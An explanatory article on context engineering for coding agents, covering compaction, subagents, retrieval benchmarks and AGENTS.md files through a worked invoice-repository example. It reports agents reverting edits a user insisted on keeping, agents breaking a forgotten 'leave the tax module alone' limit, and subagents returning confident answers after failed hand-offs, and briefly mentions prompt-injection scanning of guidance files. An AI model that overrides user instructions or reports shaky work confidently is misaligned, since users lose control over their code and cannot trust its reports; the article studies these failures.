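*Anthropic’s Practical Approach to Context Engineering for AI Agents*, from Shi's AI Notebook, mentions tests on 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, in which performance dropped unevenly as inputs grew longer. Developers have since replaced these 2025 models, so the tests are a poor guide to the size of the effect in 2026.

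Indirect evidence suggests that an instruction's position in the context window matters less for newer models. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) explains that earlier Claude models sometimes needed instructions repeated, and were more likely to follow instructions at the end of the window than at the start. For newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, the company deleted the repeats and more than 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions, and it reports no measurable loss on its own coding evaluations.

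The old bias mattered for keeping an agent to its task because developers often state their limits in the first message. If newer models have less of it, they should give more weight to an early limit. But Anthropic changed the instructions rather than the length of the input, and the shorter instructions also contained fewer contradictions. The result doesn't show how reliably a 2026 model would recall one line of `billing/dates.py` among 500,000 tokens of other code.

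### Making room in the window

Harnesses differ widely in what they do as the context window fills. According to Barbaste and colleagues, mini-SWE-agent keeps the whole history, Gemini CLI condenses it using a graph, and Codex has the agent maintain a memory that carries over between sessions.

The mildest method is pruning, which deletes old tool results. In the worked run, the agent no longer needs the 5,000 tokens of matches for "invoice" once it has found the import job's file. If the harness had deleted them after the second step, it would have avoided sending 25,000 of the 39,000 tokens. Anthropic considers pruning one of the safest ways to save room, and it leaves the developer's messages intact. However, the agent may later need something the harness has deleted, such as the lines showing how `tax/quarters.py` used the date. It can search again if it realises this, but it may instead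 rely on its own earlier remark about the file. Pruning also invalidates part of the server's cached computation.

Compaction removes more. Claude Code asks the model to summarize the message history, keeping design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it accessed most recently. Anthropic advises developers to start with a summary prompt that captures every relevant piece of information and only then trim, because a detail may turn out to matter later.

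The shop developer's opening instruction to "leave the tax module alone" can easily be lost this way. The agent follows it by not editing the module, so the history contains no edit or error related to the instruction that would lead the summariser to include it. The summary records the leap-year fix and the fact that three modules expect dates as text, but omits the instruction. When the developer then asks for proper date objects throughout, the agent updates all three callers, including `tax/quarters.py`.

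Repeated compaction adds to the risk. In the Latent Space interview, Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code with Cherny, said that after a few compactions the user's original intent may be weaker and the model may forget some of what the user first told it. She gave no rate, but if each summary had an independent 90% chance of keeping an instruction, the instruction would survive five compactions only 59% of the time.

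One remedy is for the agent to write its plan, progress and findings to a file such as `NOTES.md`, which stays outside the context window, and to read the file again after a compaction. Anthropic's example is Claude playing Pokémon, where the model kept maps and running tallies in its notes over thousands of steps and continued from them after its context was reset. However, the notes contain only what the agent chose to record, and they can become outdated, as an index can. For example, a note that `parse_invoice_date` returns text is wrong once the agent changes what the function returns. A developer can write "do not edit `tax/`" in the notes at the start, but this works only if the agent reads the file before each new piece of work.

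The agent can also hand part of the search to a subagent, a second agent with its own context window. According to Anthropic, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens exploring and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. This keeps false starts out of the main agent's context, but the main agent can't see what the summary leaves out. For example, a subagent might correctly report that three other modules call this function but not mention that they all expect text. The main agent could then make the change that breaks them.

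A subagent with an empty window also has only the information the main agent passes to it. If the main agent assigns a repair without passing on the rule about the tax module, the subagent can break that rule unknowingly. The *fork* in Claude Code avoids this. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a forked subagent that inherits the parent's full context and returns a bounded result. The fork receives the user's limits if they are still in the parent's window, but it also starts with the rest of the parent's accumulated text, so it loses the benefit of an empty window.

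### When the code changes during the task

Even with agentic search, the context window can become outdated because the developer may edit a file after the agent has read it. Tan and colleagues analysed SWE-chat, a collection of real coding-agent sessions, and found user edits in 59.0% of the sessions. This figure doesn't show how often those edits conflicted with the agent's work.

To test the difficult case, the researchers made conflicting edits of their own. They ran three models on each task and found the lines that the models' repairs had in common. A separate agent then wrote a plausible but wrong change near those lines, with an average length of seven lines. The researchers checked that the change did not solve the task by itself and that the original developers' fix no longer passed when applied on top of it. In the shop, such an edit might make the date function move every 29 February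 invoice to 28 February.

When the agent under test read or changed the affected lines, the harness applied the edit and sent a message from a simulated user who believed the edit was correct. This happened up to three times per task. The first message asked the agent to continue from the edit, and the third insisted that the agent stop reverting it.

On the 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the nine models' solve rates were on average 7.7 percentage points lower than when they worked alone. GPT 5.5 lost 1.3 points and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8, while Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. MiniMax M2.7 fell from third place to eighth, so how well a model repaired code when working alone did not predict how well it would cope with interference. The average losses were 4.9 points on 25 longer tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 3.4 on 25 from DeepSWE, where several models solved almost nothing even without interference.

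The interruption itself seems to have done little harm. When the researchers gave seven of the models a small helpful edit, their average score fell by 0.1 points, compared with 7.2 for the conflicting edits. The comparison is imperfect because the harness delivered the helpful edit once and the conflicting one up to three times. In a smaller test with one run per model, a single conflicting edit lowered MiniMax M2.7's score by 12 points, although GLM 5.1's rose by 1.5.

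The researchers also examined 526 failed runs on tasks that the same model had solved alone, and used GPT 5.5 to label the causes. In 63.3% of the runs, the user's wrong code was still active at the end. In another 13.9%, the agent had replaced it with other wrong code. In 11.6%, the agent had corrected the code locally but not the connected parts, such as its callers. Stopping after the fifth step of the worked run would be the same mistake.

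These scores are an imperfect measure of whether an agent keeps to its task, because the benchmark counts only whether the tests pass. An agent can score higher by removing code that the user explicitly told it to keep. Claude Opus 4.8 typically used Git to revert the edit and then rewrote that part of the file. A real developer might prefer the agent to stop and explain the conflict, but the benchmark gives no credit for that. Deference to the user can't explain all the failures, because four models still lost between 1.0 and 9.5 points when the harness applied the edit silently.

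Other agents may be changing the code at the same time. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) reports that, of 2,807 repositories where agents had submitted pull requests, 40.2% had at least two of these open at once. Separate working copies keep agents from overwriting one another's files. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a background session moves into its own copy by default before it edits anything, but members of an agent team share one, so the user has to assign each member different files.

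*AgentRoom* (2026) describes a shared workspace in which agents announce which file they intend to edit. Its main set of runs had no semantic conflicts, which are edits that merge cleanly as text but don't work together. The paper compares this with a rate of 5–10% for CodeCRDT, where agents edit the same text simultaneously.

Separate copies of a repository can hide a semantic conflict until the merge. Suppose one agent changes `parse_invoice_date` to return date objects and updates all three callers in its own copy. A second agent, in another copy, adds a refund module that calls the function and treats the result as text. The first agent could search for callers after every edit and still find only three. Git would merge the two branches without reporting a conflict, and the refund module would crash the first time it ran.

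## How well agents find the code they need

The worked search for the leap-day fault was an illustration, and nothing in it went wrong. To measure real agents, researchers decide which files or lines a task needs, called its gold context, and compare them with what the agent retrieved. If $A$ is the set of files the agent retrieved and $G$ is the gold context, the usual scores are

$$P = \frac{|A \cap G|}{|A|} \qquad R = \frac{|A \cap G|}{|G|} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

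Precision, $P$, is the share of the retrieved files that the task needed. Recall, $R$, is the share of the needed files that the agent retrieved. F1 is their harmonic mean, which lies closer to the lower of the two.

Suppose annotators judge that the invoice ticket needs four files, `billing/dates.py` and the three modules that call it. An agent opens ten files, including `billing/dates.py`, `billing/reminders.py` and `reports/monthly.py`, but not `tax/quarters.py`. Its precision is 3/10, or 0.30, its recall is 3/4, or 0.75, and its F1 is 0.43. An agent that opened only `billing/dates.py` would have a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.40. The two F1 scores are close because the formula counts a missed file and an unneeded file equally. In practice, an agent that misses `tax/quarters.py` can break the tax module, while opening seven unneeded files uses up some tokens.

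The scores also depend on the unit being counted, such as files or lines. If the agent reads 80 lines of `billing/dates.py` to see a 12-line function, it has found the right file, but its line-level precision for that file is only 0.15.

### Scores against annotated code

*CONTEXTBENCH* (2026) applies these measures to 1,136 tasks from 66 repositories in eight programming languages. The researchers pooled four existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, removed duplicates, and then favoured tasks that few agents had solved or whose fixes touched many scattered files. The scores therefore reflect a harder mix of tasks than the source benchmarks contain.

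Annotators started from the developers' own fix and traced the code connected to it, which took about 40 minutes per task. To check the result, the researchers gave GPT-5 only the annotated code and had it write several patches, typically five. If at least one passed the task's tests, the code counted as sufficient, and another annotator removed whatever looked redundant. If none passed, two more annotators tried in turn, and then the three agreed on a final version. Some gold contexts may therefore have been accepted by agreement alone, without a passing patch. On average, a gold context contains four files and about 460 lines.

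The researchers ran five harnesses with GPT-5 on 500 of the tasks, then ran the simplest harness with three other models. Before submitting a patch, each agent had to list the files and line ranges it had used, and the scores measure how closely this list matches the gold context. A "block" is a whole function, class or similar definition.

| Harness and model | Files: recall / precision / F1 | Blocks: recall / precision / F1 | Lines: recall / precision / F1 | Tasks solved |
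|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5 | 0.68 / 0.71 / 0.63 | 0.65 / 0.37 / 0.38 | 0.61 / 0.30 / 0.31 | 47.2% |
| Agentless, GPT-5 | 0.61 / 0.35 / 0.39 | 0.33 / 0.34 / 0.24 | 0.46 / 0.32 / 0.38 | 45.2% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5 | 0.73 / 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.63 / 0.31 / 0.29 | 0.48 / 0.23 / 0.21 | 49.0% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 0.73 / 0.40 / 0.46 | 0.51 / 0.28 / 0.19 | 0.47 / 0.20 / 0.13 | 49.0% |
| Prometheus, GPT-5 | 0.72 / 0.34 / 0.40 | 0.65 / 0.26 / 0.29 | 0.58 / 0.20 / 0.23 | 51.2% |
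| mini-SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 / 0.67 / 0.62 | 0.63 / 0.45 / 0.42 | 0.59 / 0.37 / 0.34 | 53.0% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Devstral 2 | 0.66 / 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.48 / 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.40 / 0.49 / 0.33 | 40.2% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 / 0.75 / 0.60 | 0.39 / 0.63 / 0.40 | 0.31 / 0.53 / 0.31 | 36.4% |

The simplest harness, mini-SWE-agent, searches with ordinary shell commands. Agentless adds embedding search, SWE-agent and OpenHands add special tools for moving around the files, and Prometheus adds a code graph. With GPT-5, mini-SWE-agent had the best F1 for files and blocks, and the paper concludes that the more elaborate harnesses may be over-engineered. Agentless had the best F1 for lines, but that score is probably not comparable with the others. It exactly matches the F1 calculated from Agentless's average precision and recall, while the other scores are lower than their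 averages would give, as expected if the researchers computed F1 for each task and then averaged.

The harnesses rank differently by solve rate. Three of the four elaborate harnesses solved more tasks than mini-SWE-agent, and Prometheus solved the most, 256 of 500 compared with mini-SWE-agent's 236. (He Ye, a corresponding author of the benchmark, also co-wrote the paper that introduced Prometheus.) The 20-task gap could be chance. Still, the same three harnesses had higher file recall than mini-SWE-agent, while Agentless had the lowest recall and the lowest solve rate. Five harnesses provide only weak evidence, but this pattern would be expected if missing a file does more harm than reading an extra one.

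Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2, which solved the fewest tasks, had higher precision than recall at every level. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that all four models favour recall over precision, although GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did favour recall for blocks and lines. GPT-5 took about six retrieval steps per task and read 119 lines at each, while Devstral 2 took 22 steps, read about 12 lines at each, and cost twice as much. All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

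Agents often saw code they needed but left it out of their final lists. The researchers logged all the code each agent inspected and compared it with that agent's list. GPT-5 dropped 18% of the gold code it had seen, Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 20%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 each dropped more than 43%. The paper treats this as a likely reason for the low solve rates of the last two models. But each list is the agent's own account, so it may omit code the agent relied on or include code that had no effect on its patch.

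The researchers also traced individual failures. In one task, OpenHands had to fix a bug that made the web framework Django ignore a time-zone setting for several kinds of database. It searched for the name of a function that only the MySQL code uses, and repaired only that code, although a directory listing had shown it the folders for SQLite and Oracle. It had also reproduced the bug in SQLite, because it couldn't run MySQL.

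In a task from the Python library Requests, Prometheus found the right class and read two of its methods, but not the constructor, which sets up each new object. Its patch passed the constructor a kind of value it could not accept, and 26 tests failed. A score based on which files an agent finds would still count the file containing the class as found.

Some of the source repositories are also well known, which makes searching easier. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a program that changes how a repository looks without changing what it does. When SWE-bench Verified repositories were disguised this way, the solve rate fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The agents also took more actions, and more than 80% of the extra actions were for exploring the repository and locating code. A private codebase like the shop's would presumably be closer to the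 disguised case, since its file locations wouldn't be in a model's training data.

### The next file to read

A gold context traced from a finished fix doesn't show what the agent should look at first. Qin and Xie (2026), in *Agent Retrieval Bench*, define relevance as the next file an agent needs to read, even if its text has little in common with the query. Their benchmark contains 427 queries from the development records of 25 repositories, and 345 of them have at least one right answer. The queries come in four kinds:

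- Given a change to the code, find the related tests (106 queries).
- Given a reviewer's comment on one file, find the other files needed to deal with it (80).
- Given the output of a failed run, find the source file that caused the failure (101).
- Given an edit to one file, find the other files that the change affects (58).

No retrieval method was best in every test. Of two embedding models from the same family, the smaller tended to rank its first correct file higher, while the larger found more of the correct files in its top 20 results. When only 8,000 tokens of code were allowed, a repository map exposed more of the needed files than any other method. The best method also varied between the four kinds of query.

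Qin and Xie also examined logged runs of interactive agents on the 287 queries of the first three kinds. An agent using an OpenAI model read an average of 3.2 files per query and reached no right file on 35% of the queries. Codex looked at about six files per query and reached no right file on 27% to 29%. When the agents reached a right file, they typically did so by their second or third step. An agent that has opened several files without finding anything useful may need a different starting point, although these figures don't show whether a longer search would have helped.

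For the other 82 queries, the correct answer is to return no file. In 50 of them, a user reported a real problem, but the project's maintainers traced it to another project, an outside service or the user's own mistake. The remaining 32 pair a problem with an unrelated repository. The researchers let retrieval systems return nothing when their confidence fell below a threshold. This seemed to work on the two groups combined, but it did not improve results on the 50 real cases.

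Such cases matter for an agent that works unattended. If the shop's invoices failed because a supplier's system sent malformed dates, searches would still return date-handling code, and some of it would probably look suspicious. An agent that can't recognise that the fault is outside the repository is likely to change that code anyway.

*SWE-Explore*, a benchmark released in June 2026, takes its reference answers from agents instead of annotators. For each of 848 issues from 203 repositories, the researchers collected runs in which agents had solved the issue and extracted the lines the agents had consulted. Each method tested returns a ranked list of code regions totaling no more than a fixed number of lines. Agents that explored the repository scored clearly above classical retrieval, which ranks the code without exploring it. Modern methods were good at finding the right files and differed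 mainly in how well they covered and ranked the right lines.

This way of building the benchmark could favour agents, because one agent is likely to open the same code as another. ContextBench's annotators avoided this problem by working from the developers' fix, but they may have left out code that helps an agent understand the fault without being connected to the repair.

### Comparing methods directly

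A fairer test of search methods keeps the model and the tasks the same. The CNCF post compares three set-ups of Claude Opus 4.6 on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines that has several million lines of code. Each set-up received the bug reports behind nine open pull requests and had five minutes per attempt.

| What the agent could use | Average time | Model calls | Total tokens |
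|---|---|---|---|
| Index only | 1 min 16 s | 4 | 187,000 |
| Index first, then a local copy of the code | 2 min 25 s | 8 | 264,000 |
| Local copy only, with text search | 2 min 24 s | 6 | 189,000 |

The index combined keyword and embedding search. It made the agent faster than text search did but saved almost no tokens, because each query returned a lot of code. Agents with both the index and text search used the most tokens because they made more calls.

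The author graded every patch from 0 to 4 on five points, such as whether it changed the right files and whether it covered every place that needed changing. The post doesn't list the grades, so readers can't check which set-up produced the best repairs. The index came from a tool called KAITO, which the author calls "perfect" for very large repositories. He doesn't say whether he has any connection with it.

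The individual failures are more useful than the averages. On one bug, the agent with only the index corrected one sorting function and missed a second. On another, both agents with a local copy saw that the code already contained part of the fix and stopped without making the other change it needed. On a third, all three agents repaired the main fault but not the code connected to it. All three did well when the bug report named the file, the function and the expected behaviour. The author concluded that the larger problem was working out what else had to change, having expected success to depend mostly on retrieval.

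Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues at Yildiz Technical University and the company Intellica ran a much larger comparison in *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026). They tested four models with two agent designs, using 720 questions, such as how a class enforces validation, about 15 Python repositories. In the semantic design, one agent queried an embedding index and read files. In the deep agentic search design, a planning agent delegated exploration to a subagent, which used text search and returned a short result.

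The semantic design answered 65.2% of the questions correctly, and the subagent design answered 46.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers, and on a sample of 800 it agreed with the majority of three human engineers 84% of the time. Based on the reported costs, each correct answer cost about 32 cents with the semantic design and 74 cents with the subagent design, averaged over the models.

Every model answered more accurately with the index than with the subagent, but Gemini 3 Flash accounts for much of the average gap of 19 percentage points. It answered 89.3% of questions correctly with the index and 39.7% with the subagent. The average gap for the other three models was about nine points. The two Gemini 2.5 models were much faster with the subagent, however. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, typically took two and a half minutes with the subagent and nearly seven with the index.

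The index's advantage shrank as repositories grew, but in SymPy, the largest at 861,000 lines, it was still 13.7 points on the 100-point answer score. This conflicts with Cursor's claim that its index helped most in large codebases, although Cursor's agent also had text search.

The experiment's design makes it hard to tell whether text search or delegation caused the lower scores. No agent searched text within its own context window, as the agent on the invoice ticket did, and no subagent used the index. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues argue that the different tools define the two designs, which is reasonable for comparing them as packages but doesn't establish what caused the difference in scores.

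The causes of failure suggest that delegation was a larger problem than text search. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues traced 41.8% of the subagent design's failures to the exchange between planner and subagent. A blog post about the study, *Deep Agentic Search vs Semantic Search*, reports that 91% of these breakdowns ended in a fluent, confident answer. It also attributes 53.6% of the semantic design's failures and 24.4% of the subagent design's to not finding the relevant code. That is about 12% and 8% of all questions, so the subagents' text search missed the code no more often than the semantic design's index did. The comparison is rough, because a search that failed inside a subagent might have been counted as a breakdown in the exchange.

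The study used fixed snapshots of the code and asked the agents to change nothing, so its index could not go out of date. However, the index-based agent was not especially strong. It follows an earlier design that *SWE-QA-Pro* (2026) criticises for needing an index while still leaving the agent too little room to explore. *SWE-QA-Pro* reports that, with open models, such agents often did worse than older systems with a carefully built index. Its own agent for small open models uses no index, so researchers disagree about whether agents should use one.

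Different methods lost in *SWE-Explore* and the question-answering study, so their seemingly opposite conclusions may be compatible. In *SWE-Explore*, classical retrieval returned a ranked list and stopped. In the question-answering study, Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues' semantic agent could rephrase its query, open the files it found and search again. Both results are consistent with the view that repeated searching helps, and helps most when the agent doing the work sees the code itself, but neither study tested this directly.

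None of these comparisons includes an agent with a language server, which should be the best tool for listing a function's callers. A language server usually needs an exact position in a file to look up references, so the agent would still have to find the function some other way first.

### From finding code to repairing it

Both *SWE-Explore* and ContextBench report that agents with better retrieval scores also repair more bugs. Part of that link could arise because a stronger model is likely to be better at both searching and programming. To separate the two, an experiment has to give the same model different context. Yu and colleagues did this by adding search results to the first prompt, and the gain came mostly from saving money for more passes. In a small trial by Qin and Xie on 45 queries, agents that started with retrieved files chose better files, with less exploring, than agents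 that started with random ones. Agents that started with the right files did much better still. But the trial involved no repairs, and Qin and Xie explicitly decline to claim that better retrieval leads to more successful patches.

One Kubernetes case shows why finding the right code might not reliably lead to the right repair. The correct repair passed an error up to the calling function and changed that function to tolerate it, but all three agents suppressed the error where it arose. They needed to see the calling function, but even an agent that opens it has to realise that part of the repair belongs there.

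A gold context can also be wrong for the patch an agent chooses to write. An agent that fixes the invoice ticket by correcting one operator needs to read only `billing/dates.py`. If it instead replaces the hand-written code with Python's date parser, it also needs to read the three callers, because the function would then return a different type. An agent that reads only `billing/dates.py` therefore has a recall of 1 if the gold context is based on the operator fix, but 0.25 if it is based on the parser fix.

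ContextBench examined this problem on 82 tasks that each had more than one patch that passed the tests. It traced a gold context from each patch and measured the overlap between two contexts by dividing the code they shared by all the code in either. The overlap averaged 0.95, so the choice of patch made little difference. However, the study chose patches that were equivalent in meaning. The operator fix and the parser fix both make leap-day invoices import, but they behave differently, so their contexts could overlap much less.

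A gold context checked with tests can also omit relevant code. GPT-5 could fix the leap-year check from `billing/dates.py` alone and pass every test for the ticket. An annotator might then reasonably remove the three callers from the gold context as redundant, and an agent that never looked for them would still get full recall. *CONTEXTBENCH* states that its gold contexts are compact and sufficient, not complete, and that extra code may also help an agent.

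If that agent then chooses the parser fix, it breaks the three callers, but the benchmark still records a success if the shop has no tests for them. The agent could get a high retrieval score and a passing patch despite the fault, because both results would depend on the same incomplete tests.

Qin and Xie's queries about the effects of an edit come closest to testing for this, since an agent has to find the other files that a change affects. The benchmark counts a file as a right answer if the developers went on to change it. If they had fixed the operator, they would have had no reason to change the callers, so the benchmark would not count the callers, even though an agent has to read them to know that they can stay as they are.

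## Standing guidance files in the repository

Some of what an agent needs to know for the leap-day repair isn't in the source code. The shop's developers know that the import job bills real customers unless someone changes its settings, and that the full test suite takes 25 minutes. Instead of repeating this in each ticket, they can write it in a context file, which the harness gives to the agent in every session. The two common names for this file are AGENTS.md, an open format that many harnesses read, and CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic's Claude Code looks for.

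### What the files contain

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories and found AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or both in the top folder of 26.3%. Among the 89 repositories with the most stars, the share was 59.6%. Where a project had both files, CLAUDE.md usually just pointed to AGENTS.md. Claude Code has read AGENTS.md directly since 18 September 2026, so newer projects have less need for the pointer.

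The median project had 818 words of guidance, and a tenth had more than 3,010. On average, just over half of the statements were rules and 30% were descriptions. The rest were references, such as commands and pointers to other files. Rules most often covered code conventions (74.4% of projects), building and delivery (72.6%) and how the agent should work (67.3%). About half of the projects had a rule about checking the work before declaring it finished. Roughly three-quarters of the instructions came without a reason. A language model sorted the statements, and it agreed with Zarzycki about their topics less than half the time in most checks, so the shares by topic are rough.

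An earlier survey of about 2,300 files by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found a similar emphasis. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69.9% of the files in that survey covered implementation details, 67.7% architecture and 62.3% build and run commands, but only 14.5% mentioned security. A warning like the one about billing real customers may therefore be uncommon.

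Agents write some of this text. Many harnesses have a command, often called `/init`, that tells the agent to explore the repository and write the file. Zarzycki found signs of such a command in 15.8% of projects, which is probably an undercount because some tools leave no recognisable trace.

### When a harness loads them

The source code that Barbaste and colleagues compared shows two main ways to load guidance files. Codex builds its guidance from the AGENTS.md files between the project's top folder and the folder where the agent is working. Mistral Vibe loads the top-level file at the start and adds a nested one when the agent first reads a file in that folder or its subfolders. Gemini CLI and OpenCode also add nested files during the task.

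Suppose the shop has one AGENTS.md in its top folder, another in `billing/` and a third in `tax/`. If the developer starts Codex in the top folder, it loads only the top-level file. If she starts it in `billing/`, it loads the top-level and billing files but not the tax file. Mistral Vibe would add the billing file when the agent opened `billing/dates.py`. In the worked search, though, the agent found the call in `tax/quarters.py` through a text search and never opened that file, so it wouldn't have received the tax guidance.

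Nested files add to the general ones, and the harness doesn't resolve contradictions between them. Codex joins the files from most general to most specific, and Barbaste and colleagues note that a later file takes precedence only by its position. If the top file requires the full test suite and the billing file requires only the billing tests, the model has to decide which rule applies. Codex also supports a file called AGENTS.override.md that developers can use to replace the usual guidance.

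Other harnesses load only one of several possible guidance files. Hermes looks for its own file first, then AGENTS.md, then CLAUDE.md, and uses the first it finds. If a project kept different rules in AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, Hermes would ignore the ones in CLAUDE.md without warning. Hermes also scans each file for signs of prompt injection and blocks the whole file if it finds any.

A file of ordinary length takes up little of the context window. At about four tokens for every three words, the median project's guidance comes to 1,100 tokens. Resending it on every pass of the forty-pass session described earlier adds 44,000 tokens, less than 2% of that session's 2.5 million. The work that the instructions cause adds more tokens than the file itself.

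### Tests of whether they help

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four combinations of harness and model on two benchmarks. The first consisted of 300 SWE-bench tasks from repositories without context files. They built the second, CTXBENCH, from 138 tasks in 12 less-known Python projects whose developers had written such files. On SWE-bench, adding a context file written by the agent's own model lowered the average success rate by about half a percentage point. CTXBENCH also allowed a comparison with the developers' files.

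| CTXBENCH tasks solved | No file | Model-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Neither developer-written nor model-written files made a statistically significant difference compared with no file (p ≈ 0.21 and p ≈ 0.37, respectively). The developer-written files did outperform the model-written ones (p ≈ 0.04). Most of the average gain from developer-written files came from Qwen, the weakest model, while Claude Code did slightly worse with them than with no file.

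On CTXBENCH, guidance files raised the average cost per task by 23% when a model wrote them and by about 19% when the developers did, and the agents took three to four more steps. They ran more tests, searched more and read more files. GPT-5.2 also used about 20% more reasoning tokens (text a model writes to itself before acting) with the developers' files. File length had no clear effect on cost.

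Agents did this extra work partly because they were following the file's instructions. They used the Python tool `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. But descriptions of the codebase didn't help them reach the right files sooner. GPT-5.1 mini also spent steps looking for the context file and rereading it, although the harness had already put it in the model's context window.

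Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that model-written files mostly repeated existing documentation. They deleted the documentation from the repositories and retested three of the four combinations. The model-written files then improved results by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. A generated file may therefore be useful in a project with no other documentation.

The experiment has limits that matter for the shop. All the tasks were in Python, which models know well, and each agent tried each task once. A model had rewritten CTXBENCH's task descriptions to be precise, and they averaged 212 words, so a context file had fewer gaps to fill than it would with the shop's seven-word ticket. The score depended only on tests, so an agent gained nothing by following a naming convention, even if the project's developers would have rejected a patch that ignored it.

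*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compares giving an agent no guidance, the full AGENTS.md on every turn, or a set of topic files that it could read on demand. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17, from three Python repositories, with three attempts per task under each condition. In that order, Claude Code passed 24, 25 and 25 of its 45 attempts per condition, and Codex passed 30, 29 and 27 of its 51.

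An ordinary significance test can miss a difference because the study is small, so Khatri added an equivalence test, which checks whether the plausible differences all fall within a stated margin. They fell within 10 percentage points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex. This is weaker evidence of equivalence than it appears, because most tasks passed every time or failed every time, leaving few where guidance could change the result. Khatri calculates that a study this size would detect a true difference of 30 points only 57% of the time, and that reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks. For two of the repositories, the topic files were also 10 to 18 times as long as the AGENTS.md, so that condition changed the content of the guidance as well as how it was delivered.

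Khatri's failed runs suggest why the files made so little difference. In one near miss, the agent was supposed to refresh a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure instead. A general guide to the repository would not normally correct that kind of design mistake.

The files could still change how an agent worked. One repository's AGENTS.md contained a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt without guidance, 2.4 times with AGENTS.md and 1.7 times with the topic files. It finished about 24% sooner with either form of guidance. The comparison covers at most five tasks, and Khatri treats it as exploratory.

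### Studies that found a benefit

In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Codex on 124 small changes from ten repositories, with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median run time fell from 99 seconds to 70, and the median output fell from 2,925 tokens to 2,440. They checked 50 outputs to make sure they weren't empty or trivial, but did not measure whether the code was correct, so the study doesn't show whether the faster runs produced equally good patches.

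The three studies got different results when they gave Codex a context file. Lulla and colleagues found that it worked faster, Gloaguen and colleagues found that it cost more, and Khatri found almost no change in time or output. The studies used different models and tasks, and Lulla and colleagues limited their tasks to changes of at most 100 lines in five files. Their speedup may have come from the small size of these changes, since a short description of the project could save a large share of the work, but none of the studies tested this explanation.

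One study, *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (Shepard and Albrecht, 2026), did find that an agent solved more tasks with a guidance file. A model invented ten small bugs in a repository, tried to fix each one using a draft guidance file, judged its own attempts and revised the file. It repeated this three to five times with new bugs. On SWE-bench Verified, a small Qwen model solved 33.0% of tasks with the refined file, 28.3% with the first draft and 25.5% with no guidance.

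With the refined file, the agent submitted usable patches on more tasks, but about 59% of usable patches were correct with or without it. Yu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they added search results to the first prompt. In both studies the agent worked under a tight limit, in this study a context window of 16,000 tokens. A larger model with a longer context window may gain less. A file tuned for one model also disrupted the work of another.

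### Whether agents follow them

Naming a tool in a context file clearly increases its use, but other instructions have less predictable effects. Voria and colleagues wrote scripts to check whether 6,541 agent commits in 268 repositories followed individual instructions. Overall, agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they followed some consistently and others almost never. The scripts could check only instructions whose effects are visible in a commit, so they couldn't detect, for example, whether an agent had run an import job against a live billing system.

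Agents can also follow a file too closely. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated instruction file in about 90% of their choices. Adding one sentence to the guidance raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. The paper also cites McMillan's finding that the file's structure had no detectable effect on compliance across 1,650 Claude Code sessions. Developers would probably gain more from deleting outdated lines than from rearranging the file.

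### What Anthropic advises

In July 2026, Anthropic recommended that developers keep CLAUDE.md short, briefly describing what the repository is for and using most of the file for "gotchas", facts about the codebase that would surprise a newcomer. Longer instructions, such as how to verify a change, can go in separate files that the agent opens when it needs them. The advice to keep the description brief fits the finding by Gloaguen and colleagues that overviews didn't speed up the search for relevant files.

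Anthropic's main evidence, as described earlier, is that Claude Code did no worse on coding evaluations after the company removed most of its standing instructions. This is weaker support for the advice because Anthropic was testing its own product. The removed instructions were also general advice for every project, whereas a good context file contains facts about one project that a model could not know.

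The test measured coding results but not whether the agent kept to its task. Some of the old instructions limited the agent, such as a rule against creating planning or analysis documents unless the user asked for them. If an agent now adds an unwanted document to a correct repair, the tests still pass and a coding evaluation is unlikely to record a loss. None of the studies by Gloaguen, Khatri, Lulla and their colleagues counted unneeded edits or unauthorised actions either.

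### A file for the invoice repository

For the shop, a useful file could be very short:

```
# Invoice shop
Imports invoices, bills customers and prepares tax reports.

- For billing changes, run `pytest tests/billing`.
  The full suite takes 25 minutes.
- `billing/import_job.py` bills real customers by default.
  Test imports with `--sandbox`.
- Settings files name some functions, such as `date_parser`.
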